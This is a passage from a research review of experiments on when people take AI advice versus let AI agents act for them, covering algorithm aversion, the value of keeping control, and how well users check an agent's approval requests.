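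Almost nine tenths of the Delegate's advantage over the Advisor came from offers that players made without the AI. Multiplying the number of trades by the average gain gives about $506 from offers made with AI in the Advisor games and $526 in the Delegate games. For offers made without it, the totals are about $420 and $578. Players skipping the AI can't explain this, since they skipped the Delegate slightly more often than the Advisor.

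The researchers suggest that the Delegate's bolder proposals improved the whole market, so people who bargained for themselves also made better trades. But they acknowledge that unassisted trades were no better than usual in the Advisor games, which had about as many successful AI-assisted trades, of about the same quality.

They also consider whether skilled bargainers tend to play for themselves when the only help available is a Delegate. In the Delegate games, players who never used the AI for an offer did slightly better than those who did (0.218 compared with 0.201 of the maximum group gain). A good bargainer who would have improved on the Advisor's suggestion might make the same good offer alone when the Advisor isn't available, and that offer then counts as unassisted. But the same people played all three games, so this can only move good offers from the assisted category to the unassisted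 one, without increasing the total.

The total may be larger only by chance. The Delegate's gain of 0.084 over groups without AI has a p-value of .033, below the usual threshold of .05. But the researchers made three comparisons, one for each role, which makes it more likely that at least one will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the p-value was .10.

That comparison also has a weak baseline, because the groups without AI came from an earlier study with different players, though recruitment, pay and rules were the same. Comparisons among the three AI roles don't have this problem, because every group tried all three. In a supplementary analysis of individual gains, players with the Advisor earned 0.030 less than players with the Delegate, but the difference was not significant (p = .277). The analysis also adjusted for how often players and their opponents used the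 AI, so it isn't a clean comparison of the two roles.

The estimate for people who actually delegated has a further weakness, because it assumes that only they gained from the Delegate. Access to the Delegate raised an individual's gain by 0.028 on average. The researchers divided this by 0.65, the share of players who ever let it make an offer, and got 0.043. If the Delegate also helped everyone else at the table, as the researchers believe, part of the 0.028 belongs to players who never used it. They acknowledge that the 0.043 mixes the two effects.

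Time pressure may also have put the Advisor at a disadvantage. Players had 60 seconds to make a proposal, and the model took more than ten of those to answer. Players with the Advisor then had to read the recommendation and decide what to do with it, while the Delegate made the move for them. A traveller who can think overnight about a suggested flight doesn't have this time pressure.

If human filtering were costing groups money, groups in which the model made every move should have done best. In the simulations, those groups reached 0.595. Groups with access to the Delegate reached about 0.621 (the baseline of 0.537 plus 0.084), although people made roughly half of their offers themselves. The difference is small enough to be chance, but it gives no sign that letting the model make the remaining moves would have helped.

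So the experiment is good evidence of what people prefer, but only weak evidence of which arrangement earns more. It also doesn't show whether people would have delegated more if they had known how well the model played, because the researchers deliberately didn't tell them.

### When people can adjust the answer

In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people to make predictions with help from either an algorithm or another participant. One group delegated the prediction completely, while the other could adjust the source's answer before it became final.

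In the experiment Sele and Chugunova describe, students at ETH Zurich, a technical university, read short profiles of people and predicted how well each had done in a maths test. The researchers picked human estimates that almost matched the algorithm's, so students received nearly the same number whichever source they chose. They also told the students that both sources were equally accurate and were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. This is a strict test of source preference, because students had nothing to gain by choosing one over the other.

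Students who delegated completely chose the algorithm 66 per cent of the time. This share was 7 percentage points higher when students could adjust the answer. But they had to choose either the algorithm or a stranger, so the experiment can't show whether they would have delegated to either if they could have kept the task. Someone who always picks the algorithm over a stranger might still prefer their own judgment to both.

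The students who could adjust the answer also stayed closer to it when it came from the algorithm. The two sources gave almost identical numbers, so the label must have made the difference. Here people both chose the algorithm more often and discounted it less, which we would expect if people hand more decisions to the source whose advice they weigh more. But these are group averages, so they don't show whether the students who favoured the algorithm were also the ones who followed it most closely.

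Students who adjusted the answers made them less accurate on average. They were also less likely to change a badly wrong recommendation than a slightly wrong one, and when they did change the badly wrong ones, they tended to make smaller changes. This happened with both sources. An approval step or a right to edit is supposed to catch the worst mistakes, but here it was least effective against them.

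One likely reason is that the students knew nothing the algorithm didn't. The worst errors occur when a profile is misleading, and students who read the same profile are misled too. Suppose a pupil with excellent grades had a fever on the day of the test. The algorithm predicts a score near the top, but the pupil scores near the bottom. A student who reads about the excellent grades will find the prediction reasonable and leave it alone. A teacher who had seen the pupil that morning could have corrected it.

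### Why a right to edit can still improve results

People can also make forecasts themselves instead of choosing between two other sources. In the three studies of *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) paid participants for accurate forecasts and let them use either their own or those of an algorithm that experts had built. Participants were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts. They also performed better as a result, which seems to contradict what happened to the students in Zurich.

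The two results are compatible because, without the right to edit, some participants would have used the algorithm's forecasts unchanged and others would have used their own. Suppose, in an invented example, that people's own forecasts miss by 20 points on average, the algorithm's miss by 15, and the algorithm's forecasts miss by 16 after people edit them. If 40 per cent of people use the algorithm when they can't edit it, the average error is 0.4 × 15 + 0.6 × 20, or 18 points. If the right to edit raises that share to 70 per cent, the average error falls to 0.7 × 16 + 0.3 × 20, or 17.2 points. The edits make the algorithm's forecasts worse, but the right to edit leads more people to use them instead of their own forecasts, which are less accurate still.

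The Zurich students couldn't benefit in this way because their alternative to the algorithm was another source that was just as accurate. Choosing the algorithm more often didn't improve their results, and their edits made the results worse. The same would be true of a user who is willing to let an agent act anyway. An option to adjust an agent's work helps most when people would otherwise refuse to use the agent.

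People seem to care more about being able to adjust an algorithm's output at all than about how much they can adjust it. Dietvorst and colleagues found that participants still preferred the modifiable algorithm when they could make only very limited changes. Tight limits prevent people from correcting large errors, so the wish to correct errors doesn't easily explain this preference on its own. The finding suggests that people also value having some part in the result.

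In these studies, people who discount an algorithm do so by keeping the task for themselves. They did this less often when they got a small concession, the right to edit the forecast. A researcher who let people choose only between delegating completely and doing everything themselves would underestimate their opinion of the algorithm.

### The final say against better results

Keeping control usually involves a trade-off, because a person who insists on it may have to accept a worse result. Two sets of experiments varied both control and the quality of the result.

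In the first study, *The ABC of algorithmic aversion*, Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2023) asked 1,192 people in the United Kingdom to imagine that an algorithm or a human expert was choosing investments or a date for them. Some read that the choice would take effect automatically and that they could not influence it. Others read that it was advice they could follow or not. The promised return on the investments was 2 or 20 per cent, and the date was a 57 or 92 per cent match. Each participant read about only one combination, then rated from 1 to 7 how willing they would be to use that decision maker.

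Having the final say, with the right to refuse, raised people's willingness to use the decision maker by 0.6 to 0.8 points in all three experiments. Better results raised it by 0.6 points in the first investment experiment and 0.5 in the dating experiment, but had no significant effect in the second investment experiment. So the final say raised willingness at least as much as a return ten times as high did.

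It made little difference whether the decision maker was a human or an algorithm. In one of the investment experiments, people were less willing to use an algorithm than a human expert when they did not have the final say (4.29 compared with 5.07), but about equally willing when they did. The other two experiments did not show this pattern, so it is weak evidence that people object specifically to algorithms that act.

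In the second set, Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025, *Beyond algorithm aversion*) showed participants an algorithm and a human expert in the same table, each with its own expected result and its own rule about who had the final say. Participants rated which they preferred on a seven-point scale. The agent either moved the money from the participant's bank account automatically or waited for permission. The promised profits were 3 or 21 per cent, and the matches were 75 or 95 per cent accurate. (The abstract gives a total of 841 participants, but the three samples in the paper add up to 631.)

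| Task | Effect of a better result | Effect of the final say |
|---|---|---|
| Investing, imagined | 2.1 to 2.4 points | 0.5 to 0.7 points |
| Investing £1 | 1.9 to 2.0 points | Not significant |
| Dating, imagined | 1.2 to 1.3 points | 1.7 points |

For investments, the final say now matters much less than the return, the reverse of the earlier experiments, even though the amounts are almost the same. The most plausible reason is that people can now compare returns. Someone who sees a 2 per cent return on its own may not know whether that is poor, but will certainly notice losing control of their own bank account. When they also see a 21 per cent return, they can tell how much money they would give up to keep the right to refuse.

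The same person could therefore seem to care a lot or a little about keeping control, depending on how a company presents an agent. Many customers might decline if a booking service asks only "May we buy tickets automatically?", but some of them would probably agree if it added that automatic purchases have been €40 cheaper on average.

The experiment with real money is weaker evidence than it looks, because the stakes were tiny. Participants received £1 from the researchers to invest, so they had little to lose. Those with the final say could press one button to buy or another to withdraw. The researchers also chose a sample large enough to detect medium effects, so they could easily have missed a small effect of control like the one they found with imaginary money.

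In dating, unlike investment, only the person choosing can say what a good result is. A profit of 21 per cent is better than 3 per cent for everyone, but a person may refuse a "95 per cent match" for reasons the matching service never asked about. People therefore have a practical reason to want the final say in dating, besides any pleasure they take in choosing. Most purchases that people might delegate fall between the two. A cheaper ticket is better if everything else is equal, but only the traveller knows how much she dislikes a six o'clock departure.

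Like the Zurich students, the participants in these experiments couldn't choose to do the task themselves. Even those with the final say could only accept or reject the agent's proposal, not compromise. The experiments measured how much people's choice between agents depends on having this approval step, but not how many people would rather have no agent.

### What people will give up to decide for themselves

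To measure how much someone values control, a researcher has to offer them money to give it up. *Measuring Preferences for Algorithms* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2024) does this with a menu that varies how much participants earn if they hand a decision to an algorithm.

To illustrate such a menu, suppose a correct forecast pays €10. A participant thinks she is right 60 per cent of the time and knows that the algorithm is right 80 per cent of the time, so she expects to earn €6 on average from her own forecast and €8 from the algorithm's. If she cares only about money, she will pay any fee below €2 to let the algorithm decide. If she refuses until the researcher adds a bonus of €1, she is willing to give up an expected €3 to decide for herself.

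This calculation is correct only if she knows how good the algorithm is. If she believes it is right half of the time, its forecast is worth €5 to her, and she will demand the same €1 bonus even if she doesn't care about control. Her refusal therefore doesn't show whether she prefers to decide for herself or has a low opinion of the algorithm.

Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf therefore ran the experiment both with and without information about the algorithm's performance, a comparison that the experiment with the shapes lacked. Participants who had the information were more willing to rely on the algorithm when ceding control cost more than trusting their own assessment, but they still used it less than they should have. The result supports the prediction that people will delegate more to a good agent if they know how accurate it is.

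In *Delegating in the Age of AI*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025) ran two later experiments to test whether this reluctance has anything to do with machines. They measured how willing each participant was to delegate to an AI agent and, separately, to a human one. One experiment was about hiring and the other about forecasting, and participants' earnings depended on their choices. Participants delegated too little to both agents, even when they knew the agents performed better than they did, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI than to the human.

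If people kept decisions because they distrusted AI, they should have delegated more readily to the human. The researchers conclude that the reluctance may come less from distrust of AI than from a general preference for making decisions themselves. Overconfidence is another possible explanation, because people who are told an agent performs better on average can still believe they are an exception. Overconfidence did not explain why people kept too many choices in the experiment with the shapes, but guessing between two shapes gives people less reason to think highly of their own ability than judging a job applicant does.

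This result is also relevant to the bargaining game. Zhu and colleagues consider aversion to algorithms the simplest explanation of why players preferred the Advisor, since people who only wanted to save effort would have chosen the Delegate. But the game had no human advisor or delegate. Players who reject an AI that acts for them might reject a human delegate just as firmly, and the experiments on hiring and forecasting suggest that many would.

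The players' own explanations don't fully account for their preferences. One who preferred the Advisor liked having "full control", and another who wanted no AI said they didn't trust it. The players who wanted no AI had been the least confident before the game, at 3.63 on a five-point scale compared with 4.00 to 4.25 for the others, so confidence doesn't explain their choice well. They also found the game less mentally demanding, so they may have felt less need for help.

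Not everyone wants to decide. A player who preferred the Delegate wrote, "I prefer that someone else make the decision." Such a person values handing over the task even if the agent is no more accurate, but an average over many people can hide this preference.

People might also be glad to pass on some unpleasant decisions. In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) report two experiments with 5,639 participants in which people delegated a moral decision to an AI more often than to another person, although earlier research had suggested the opposite. These experiments again compare an AI agent with a human one, but they count against the idea that people are especially unwilling to let machines act when the decision is moral.

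People might also keep a task because they enjoy it. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed 289 Americans about everyday and work activities. Those who expected an AI to save them money wanted more automation, and those who worried about losing personal fulfilment wanted less. In their written answers, people tended to want AI to do much of the work while they kept oversight, approval or the final decision. These findings are correlations and stated wishes, and the bargaining game suggests that people may use an AI with more authority than they say they want.

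People who refuse to delegate because they enjoy a task should respond differently to a reliable agent than people who refuse because they want to prevent errors. Someone who wants the final say in order to catch mistakes should need it less once the agent has a good record, but someone who likes planning holidays will keep doing it however good the agent becomes. An experimenter couldn't tell the two apart on the first day, when both refuse to delegate, but could after a hundred successful bookings.

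TWI Kreuzlingen's *Trust in interactions with AI systems* followed people's choices over several rounds of an experiment with lotteries. Most participants were happy from the start to delegate to an algorithm that always picked the lottery with the highest expected value (average payoff). Noticeably fewer delegated to an algorithm that used their earlier choices to try to predict what they would have picked themselves, although that is closer to what a personal assistant does.

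Most people kept to their initial decision about delegating. After a round in which they received nothing, they became more likely to stop delegating to the algorithm that imitated their preferences, but not to the one that always took the best odds. Dissatisfaction with the lotteries the imitating algorithm picked was not the main reason for this difference. Perhaps people accept bad luck more easily when an algorithm follows a simple rule. If they know it always takes the best odds, they can see that it chose correctly even when they lose, but if it is guessing what they would choose, they can't be sure whether a loss was bad luck or a bad guess.

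## Does the weight people give an AI's advice predict whether they will let it act?

It probably does to some degree, because both depend partly on how good people think the AI is at the task. But the evidence is indirect, because the experiments below that measure the weight of an AI's advice don't then offer participants the same AI as an agent, and the surveys about letting an AI act don't measure weights. The weight people give an AI's advice and their willingness to let it act may also differ, since people can strongly prefer one advisor without clearly giving its advice more weight, and many would consult an AI that they wouldn't let act.

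### The weight of an algorithm's advice

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, gave people identical advice and changed only the description of its source. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, read that the answer might be 163 pounds, and guessed again. The advice was the average guess of 415 earlier participants, one pound off the man's actual weight. Some people read that an algorithm had calculated it from past participants' estimates, and the rest read that it was the average of those estimates.

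| Task | Participants | Human source | Weight, human | Weight, algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone's weight | 202 | Average of past participants | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Songs' chart positions | 215 | Average of 275 people | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Romantic attraction | 286 | Average of 48 people | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Someone's weight | 102 | One participant | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| A visual estimate | 671 | One of 314 participants | 0.24 | 0.34 |

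The algorithm's advice got 0.10 to 0.16 more weight than human advice in every experiment. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers, recruited mainly through a mailing list on judgment and decision making, to predict the result on romantic attraction. On average, the researchers expected the human advice to get 0.14 more weight than the algorithm's, but it got about 0.1 less.

When the human advice came from a single person, participants had good reason to expect the algorithm to do better. That can't explain the first three results, in which the human advice also came from a group. But Minson and Mueller found that people give an estimate from several others hardly more weight than an estimate from one, so participants may not have realised how good a group's average usually is.

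People can give an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's and still give it too little. In the largest experiment, participants learned that the algorithm drew on the estimates of 314 people, while the human advisor was one person picked at random from them. If everyone is equally accurate and their errors are independent, the best weight is 0.5 for the one person and 314 ÷ 315, or almost 1, for the average of all 314. Participants gave the algorithm more weight than the human, but they fell short of the best weight by 0.66 with the algorithm and by 0.26 with the human. Similarly, someone could delegate more tasks to an AI than to a colleague and still keep many tasks that the AI would do better.

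Logg and colleagues also compared 301 online participants with 70 US government national security professionals. Both groups answered four questions, including whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union by a certain date. The online participants again gave the algorithm more weight, but the professionals gave little weight to advice from either source. As a result, the professionals forecast less accurately than the online participants when the advice came from the algorithm. If giving advice little weight does predict reluctance to delegate, professionals may be especially unwilling to hand an agent the work they know best.

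A newer experiment found no clear difference between AI and human advisors. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, had 69 people play city managers as part of a university course assignment and forecast quantities such as the number of applications for a city grant. In some rounds their only advisor was an "enterprise AI" (described as the city's decision-support system), a "personal AI" (described as an outside assistant), or a human expert. The researchers fixed all the advice beforehand.

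| Source advising alone | Average of individual weights | Single weight fitted to all rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise AI | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Personal AI | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Human expert | 0.44 | 0.55 |

The enterprise AI ranks last when a weight is calculated for each round and the results are averaged, but first when a single weight is chosen to best fit all the forecasts together. The second method gives more influence to rounds in which the advice was far from the initial estimate. Suppose a participant ignores advice that is 10 units away in one round, then moves 70 units towards advice that is 100 units away in the next. The average weight is (0 + 0.7) ÷ 2, or 0.35. The single best-fitting weight is (10 × 0 + 100 × 70) ÷ (10² + 100²), or 0.69.

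In this experiment, changing the calculation altered each source's figure by at least 0.11, which is more than the largest difference between sources, 0.10. The estimates are also imprecise, and the fitted weight for enterprise AI lies somewhere between 0.42 and 0.79. Everyone met the sources in the same order and on different tasks, so a source could seem more trusted because its task was easier.

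The two sets of results may differ because the human advisors were different. In most of the experiments by Logg and colleagues, the advisors were ordinary participants, whereas Liu and Sinchaisri described theirs as a professional. In the results that Bailey and colleagues pooled, a favourable description of the advisor was the best predictor of how much weight people gave the advice. People might therefore prefer an algorithm's advice to a stranger's but not to an expert's.

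### Choosing an advisor, and then following it

In one experiment, Logg and colleagues let 52 participants choose between advice from an algorithm and advice from another participant on the weight of the man in the photograph. Three quarters (39 people) chose the algorithm, and they then gave its advice an average weight of 0.52. The 13 who chose the other participant gave that person's advice an average weight of 0.41.

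This difference isn't statistically significant, but a significant result was unlikely with only 13 people in one group. The reported figures are compatible with the algorithm getting anything from about 0.13 less weight to 0.35 more. That range includes both zero and the difference of 0.15 among participants who had no choice of advisor. The experiment therefore shows that participants clearly preferred one source, but not whether that preference affected how much weight they gave its advice.

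Another way to look for a link is to compare people who chose the algorithm with people who were given it without a choice. If choosing an advisor reflects a high opinion of it, the choosers should give its advice more weight. They did, but only slightly (0.52 compared with 0.50). Even a strong link would barely show here, because most of the people who had no choice would probably have picked the algorithm too. If a quarter of them would have preferred the human and gave the algorithm a weight of only 0.30, while the rest gave it 0.52, their average would be 0.465, just 0.055 below that of the choosers.

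People's choice between two advisers can be a poor guide to how much weight they give each one's advice, because a choice only ranks the options. Someone who would give an algorithm's advice a weight of 0.32 and a human's 0.30 would choose the algorithm, and so would someone who would give them weights of 0.90 and 0.10. If everyone were like the first person, they would all choose the algorithm, even though its advice would influence them only slightly more than the human's.

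Logg and colleagues also suggest a psychological reason, citing Woolley and Risen (2018), who found that people prefer to follow their intuition even when they recognise that another judgment is more likely to be right. Such a person could sincerely recommend an advisor and then ignore its advice.

Earlier results are mixed. Participants in Cillo and colleagues' study expected a combination of human and algorithm to be the most accurate advisor but didn't use its advice more. The students in Zurich chose the algorithm more often and stayed closer to its answers.

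People also have to get advice before they can weigh it, and many don't bother. In later rounds of the forecasting game, participants could see the personal AI's recommendation only if they typed a code before time ran out. They obtained it in 51 per cent of rounds when the code had four characters, and in 25 per cent when it had ten. Of the 69 participants, 20 never obtained it in the ten rounds that required a code, and three obtained it every time.

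Getting the advice seems to be a fairly stable habit. Each participant had two rounds with the shortest code. If everyone had been equally likely to get the advice, independently in each round, about 34 people would have got it exactly once. Only 12 did, while 28 never got it and 29 got it both times.

Researchers can't measure how much weight people give to AI advice they never look at, so experiments that display the advice automatically can overstate its influence in ordinary use. People may also go without advice because they tried to get it and failed. When getting advice required the longest code and allowed the least time, participants failed in 31 of 58 attempts. Similarly, someone who doesn't use a booking agent may think well of it but have given up while connecting it to a calendar and a bank card.

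### What a weight ought to imply about handing over

Liu and Sinchaisri use a model that can turn a weight into a prediction about delegation, although they don't use it that way. With a single advisor, the model amounts to Bednarik and Schultze's formula for the best weight, except that people use the error variances they expect instead of the true ones. Someone who gives advice a weight of 0.4 therefore behaves as if the advisor's error variance were 1.5 times their own.

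Suppose this person can no longer mix the two answers and must either decide alone or let the AI decide. If they care only about accuracy, they should keep the decision, because they apparently think the AI is less accurate than they are. They should delegate only if they give the AI's advice a weight above 0.5. If the model described people correctly, a researcher could predict from someone's weight whether they would delegate, leaving aside any value they place on control.

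Another experiment by Logg and colleagues suggests that people don't follow this rule. Participants had to estimate how a US state ranked by number of departing airline passengers, and could earn up to a dollar for accuracy. Before estimating, they chose whose estimate would determine their bonus. Of the 197 who chose between their own estimate and a statistical model's, 66 per cent picked the model's. Of the 206 who chose between the model's estimate and another participant's, 88 per cent picked the model's.

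In the advice experiments, by contrast, the average weight of an algorithm's advice was never above 0.52. Many people may have given it more weight than the average, but if weights showed whom people considered more accurate, we would not expect two-thirds to choose the model. Participants who could choose their own estimate over the model's also rated their confidence in the model's estimate higher (3.72) than in their own (2.86). So people who move less than halfway towards an algorithm's answer may still believe that the algorithm is better than they are.

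The timing could explain this. Participants chose whose estimate would count before they had seen the facts about the state or made an estimate of their own. In an advice experiment, people have already made an estimate, and they tend to favour their own. They would then give the advice little weight because they already had an answer, not because they had a low opinion of the advisor.

However, the experiments also used different tasks and participants. The statistical model came with a flattering description, as a sophisticated model built by thoughtful and experienced analysts, while most participants in the advice experiments read little more than that an algorithm had produced the number. The description alone might have persuaded many people to hand the task to the model. To separate the explanations, a researcher would have to offer the same model for the same task to some participants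 before they make an estimate and to others afterward.

Support for the model also fell when the alternative was the participant's own estimate, even though participants were only slightly more confident in themselves than in someone else (2.86 versus 2.53). Logg and colleagues attribute this to excessive confidence in one's own judgment. A wish to decide for oneself would have the same effect, and the experiments in which people gave up money to keep control suggest it could be at least part of the reason.

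### Why delegating is more like choosing a source

A traveller deciding whether to let an agent book a trip is in much the same position as the people choosing how to earn their bonus. She hasn't seen the agent's answer, may not have one of her own, and can't hand over 40 per cent of the purchase, so she has to rely on her general opinion of the agent. Someone revising an estimate can instead look at a particular piece of advice, find it too high, and still move a little towards it. People's choices before seeing any advice are therefore probably a better guide to whether they will delegate than the weight they give advice they have seen.

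The resemblance is limited because many experiments on source preference, including the one with the photograph, offer only outside sources. The drop from 88 to 66 per cent shows that it matters whether people can choose their own judgement instead.

Even the participants who picked the model over themselves gave up very little. They still made their own estimate, and the model's estimate affected only the size of a small bonus. The model couldn't spend their money, write to their friends or do anything else they hadn't authorised. A person might let a model's estimate count towards a one-dollar bonus but refuse to let the model buy a ticket, even if they considered it just as accurate as before.

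### Willing to ask, unwilling to let it act

Park and colleagues asked participants about the same six hypothetical tasks twice, once about consulting one of three AI advisors and once about letting it act. Three tasks were personal, such as replying to an apology, and three affected other people, such as screening job candidates or dividing up a charitable donation. Participants turned down all three advisors in 12 per cent of cases when asked about consulting one, and in 38 per cent when asked about letting one act. They also turned down all three in 27 per cent of cases when the AI would draft a message that they could edit before sending, but that question used different situations.

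These percentages count choices, so they could come from everyone refusing a few tasks or from some people refusing all of them. Of the 121 participants, 114 would consult an advisor on at least one of the six tasks, but only 93 would let one act on any of them. The seven who would consult none also turned down every advisor in the other two roles. That leaves 21 people, about one in six, who would ask an AI for advice on at least one task but wouldn't let one act on any. At least 12 of them would let one draft a message, since only nine of the 114 never chose an advisor for that.

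Among these participants, willingness to consult an AI was necessary for letting it act, but not enough to predict it. People refused to let an advisor act almost as often on personal tasks (37 per cent) as on tasks that affected someone else (40 per cent), so concern for others doesn't explain why some would consult an AI but not let it act.

The advisor that argued from participants' values but recommended the opposite of what they favoured lost the lead it had while they were reading its answers. Across the new tasks, preferences shifted by 13 percentage points towards the advisor that agreed with both their values and their recommendation. Park and colleagues suggest that people may pay more attention to an advisor's decisions when they consider delegating to it. If so, the agreeing advisor's lead should have been larger for acting than for consulting, but it was 7 points for consulting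 and 2 for acting. Neither lead was statistically significant.

There is only weak evidence, from an exploratory analysis, that people refuse advice and refuse action for different reasons. Participants who ranked one value well above another were more likely to turn down all the advisors for consulting (a correlation of 0.23) and for drafting (0.29). For acting, the correlation was 0.14 and not significant. With 121 participants, the difference between 0.23 and 0.14 is too small to support a real distinction.

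### Trust in the agent for a particular task

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* found that people's trust in an AI agent was closely related to how much they wanted it to do. Each of the 289 respondents considered nine tasks from different parts of life, such as booking travel or coping with distress. For each one, they rated how far they trusted an AI agent to complete it. They also rated how much of the task they would want an AI to do if it could do the whole thing, on a five-point scale from "none" to "the entire amount".

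Respondents who trusted the agent one point more wanted 0.47 points more automation on average, after the researchers adjusted for the area of life, expected savings, privacy concerns and many other factors. Average trust and the wish to automate were both lowest for mental health and emotional support. Respondents' general attitude to AI made no measurable difference once the analysis included their trust in the agent for the specific task. This fits the finding by Cillo and colleagues that people's opinion of a particular advisor matters more than their opinion of its type. So the weight someone gives an AI's advice in a rainfall task may be a poor predictor of whether they would let the same AI answer their email.

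The figure of 0.47 probably overstates how well trust predicts whether people will let an agent act. Respondents answered both questions in one sitting about the same imagined agent, so anyone who tends to give high ratings would have scored high on both. Asking people whether they trust an agent to complete a task is also close to asking whether they would let it. Zhu and colleagues asked about trust before the bargaining game and then observed what players did, and the correlation between trust and use was only about 0.25.

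The weight people give an AI's advice is an imperfect measure of how much they trust it, and trust is an imperfect predictor of whether they will let it act. Suppose the correlation between weight and trust is 0.5, a figure invented for illustration, and the correlation between trust and letting the AI act is 0.25. If weight and delegation are connected only through trust, the correlation between them is 0.5 × 0.25, or about 0.13, and weight accounts for less than 2 per cent of the variation in delegation.

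### Measuring both in the same people

A researcher who measured the weight people give an AI's advice, then offered them the same AI as an agent, would need to ask each person many questions, because a weight measured from one question depends heavily on chance. Suppose half of the variation in single weights, and in single decisions to delegate, reflects lasting differences between people and the rest is noise. A true correlation of 0.5 would then appear as only 0.25 if the researcher measured each behaviour once, and as about 0.45 with ten measurements of each. A small study with one question of each kind could easily miss a real correlation.

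The researcher would also have to withhold the correct answers until the end. Otherwise, participants would learn during the advice task how accurate the AI was, and their later decisions to delegate could reflect that knowledge instead of their original opinion of the AI. The offer to delegate would have to come before participants answered the new question themselves. If it came afterwards, they would again be comparing the AI with a number of their own, and we would learn little about people who delegate to avoid thinking about a task.

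## Where does advice remain once an agent is at work?

An agent and its user may still exchange advice in two situations while the agent carries out a task. The agent may stop for approval, which makes the user the judge of its advice. The user may also interrupt with a correction, which makes the user the advisor and the agent the judge. Research on advice only partly applies to both situations.

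### What an approval step asks of a person

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks for approval by default before it writes to a file or runs a command, according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Suppose a programmer tells it to speed up a slow web page. The agent asks to run a command that searches the code, then to change a file, then to run another command. The programmer has no initial estimate and can only say yes or no, as is true of most approval steps.

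For the programmer, saying yes is also the easiest response, whatever she thinks of the agent. If she doesn't answer, the agent stops working. She can restart it with one keystroke, but to reject its work she has to find out what is wrong and explain it. In the rainfall task, ignoring advice took about as much effort as following it, because students had to type a final estimate whether or not they used the colleague's number.

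The programmer also gets requests one after another, and she can approve 72 of them by pressing the same key. The students judged 72 cities, but they had to come up with a new number for each. Software developer Simon Willison calls the result of such repeated approvals confirmation fatigue, and argues that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them behave safely. Earlier approvals also limit later choices. Once the agent has rewritten half of the page's code, rejecting the next change may leave her with a page that doesn't load.

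### Two users who approve equally often

Researchers can't measure people's trust in an agent just by counting how often they approve its proposals. Someone may approve a proposal because they trust the agent, because they would have done the same, or because they didn't read it.

Suppose Anna and Ben each receive 100 proposals, five of them harmful. Anna reads them all. She rejects four of the harmful ones and, by mistake, one harmless one. Ben reads none of them. He rejects five when he wants the agent to pause, and all five happen to be harmless.

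| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals approved | 95 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| Harmful proposals rejected | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Harmless proposals rejected | 1 of 95 | 5 of 95 |
| Harmful actions carried out | 1 | 5 |

Anna and Ben both approve 95 per cent of proposals. A better measure of how well they check is the percentage of harmful proposals each rejects minus the percentage of harmless ones. Anna rejects 80 per cent of harmful proposals and 1 per cent of harmless ones, so she scores 79 percentage points. Ben scores −5. Someone who rejects proposals at random will score about zero in the long run, however many they reject.

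The approval rate also depends on the agent. If 20 of the 100 proposals were harmful and Anna checked them just as well, she would reject 16 of them and about one of the other 80, and her approval rate would fall to 83 per cent. With a flawless agent, it would rise to about 99 per cent. So a company that sees its approval rate rise can't tell whether its users have become careless or its agent has improved. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*, a newsletter article, reports a 93 per cent approval rate for an agent's permission requests. Whether that is too high depends on how many of the requests should have been rejected.

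An approval rate is more informative when the agent's error rate is known. If 20 of 100 proposals are harmful and a user approves 95, the user has approved at least 15 harmful ones. A researcher could also put known errors into a simulated task and count how many of them people catch. Asking people what they would do before showing them the proposal would restore the initial estimate, but it would also make them think about the task more than they normally do.

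### What users do when they stop approving

Claude Code's users can turn off its requests for approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people with 750 sessions used it in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

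Anthropic's explanation is that people change how they supervise. Beginners check each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but the move to automatic approval probably doesn't explain all the extra interruptions. For that move alone to raise the average from 5 to 9 per cent of turns, users would have to interrupt about 21 per cent of turns under automatic approval and only 1 per cent under manual approval. (The calculation treats shares of sessions as shares of turns.) Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks or notice mistakes sooner.

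The growth of automatic approval isn't a clean measure of trust either. Anthropic points out that some users may be changing the default because they prefer a more independent agent. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the agent enough to keep using it, so they may have been more willing than others from the start to let it run without approving each action.

People do not always interrupt an agent because they doubt it. When Anthropic used Claude to sort the reasons for 500,000 interruptions, the most common was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent). Another 17 per cent occurred because the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much.

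Claude Code also stops by itself, and some of these stops are closer to advice than an approval request is. In the stops that Anthropic sampled, the agent offered the user a choice between approaches 35 per cent of the time and asked for approval or confirmation only 11 per cent of the time. A user who has to choose between two ways of speeding up a page can't just say yes automatically. On the most complex tasks, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

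Anthropic presents Claude Code's auto mode as a middle way between having the user approve every action and skipping all checks. Before the agent carries out each action, a program called a classifier checks whether it looks destructive, so the user no longer judges individual steps.

### Do people catch mistakes when they can?

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks in a simulation, such as exchanging currency, setting an alarm and planning a trip. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out one action at a time. Only half of the participants could edit the plan. Independently of this, only half could respond to each action before it happened, by pressing "Proceed", giving feedback or specifying a different action.

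| Correct results | Neither | Checking actions only | Editing the plan only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency (flawed plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
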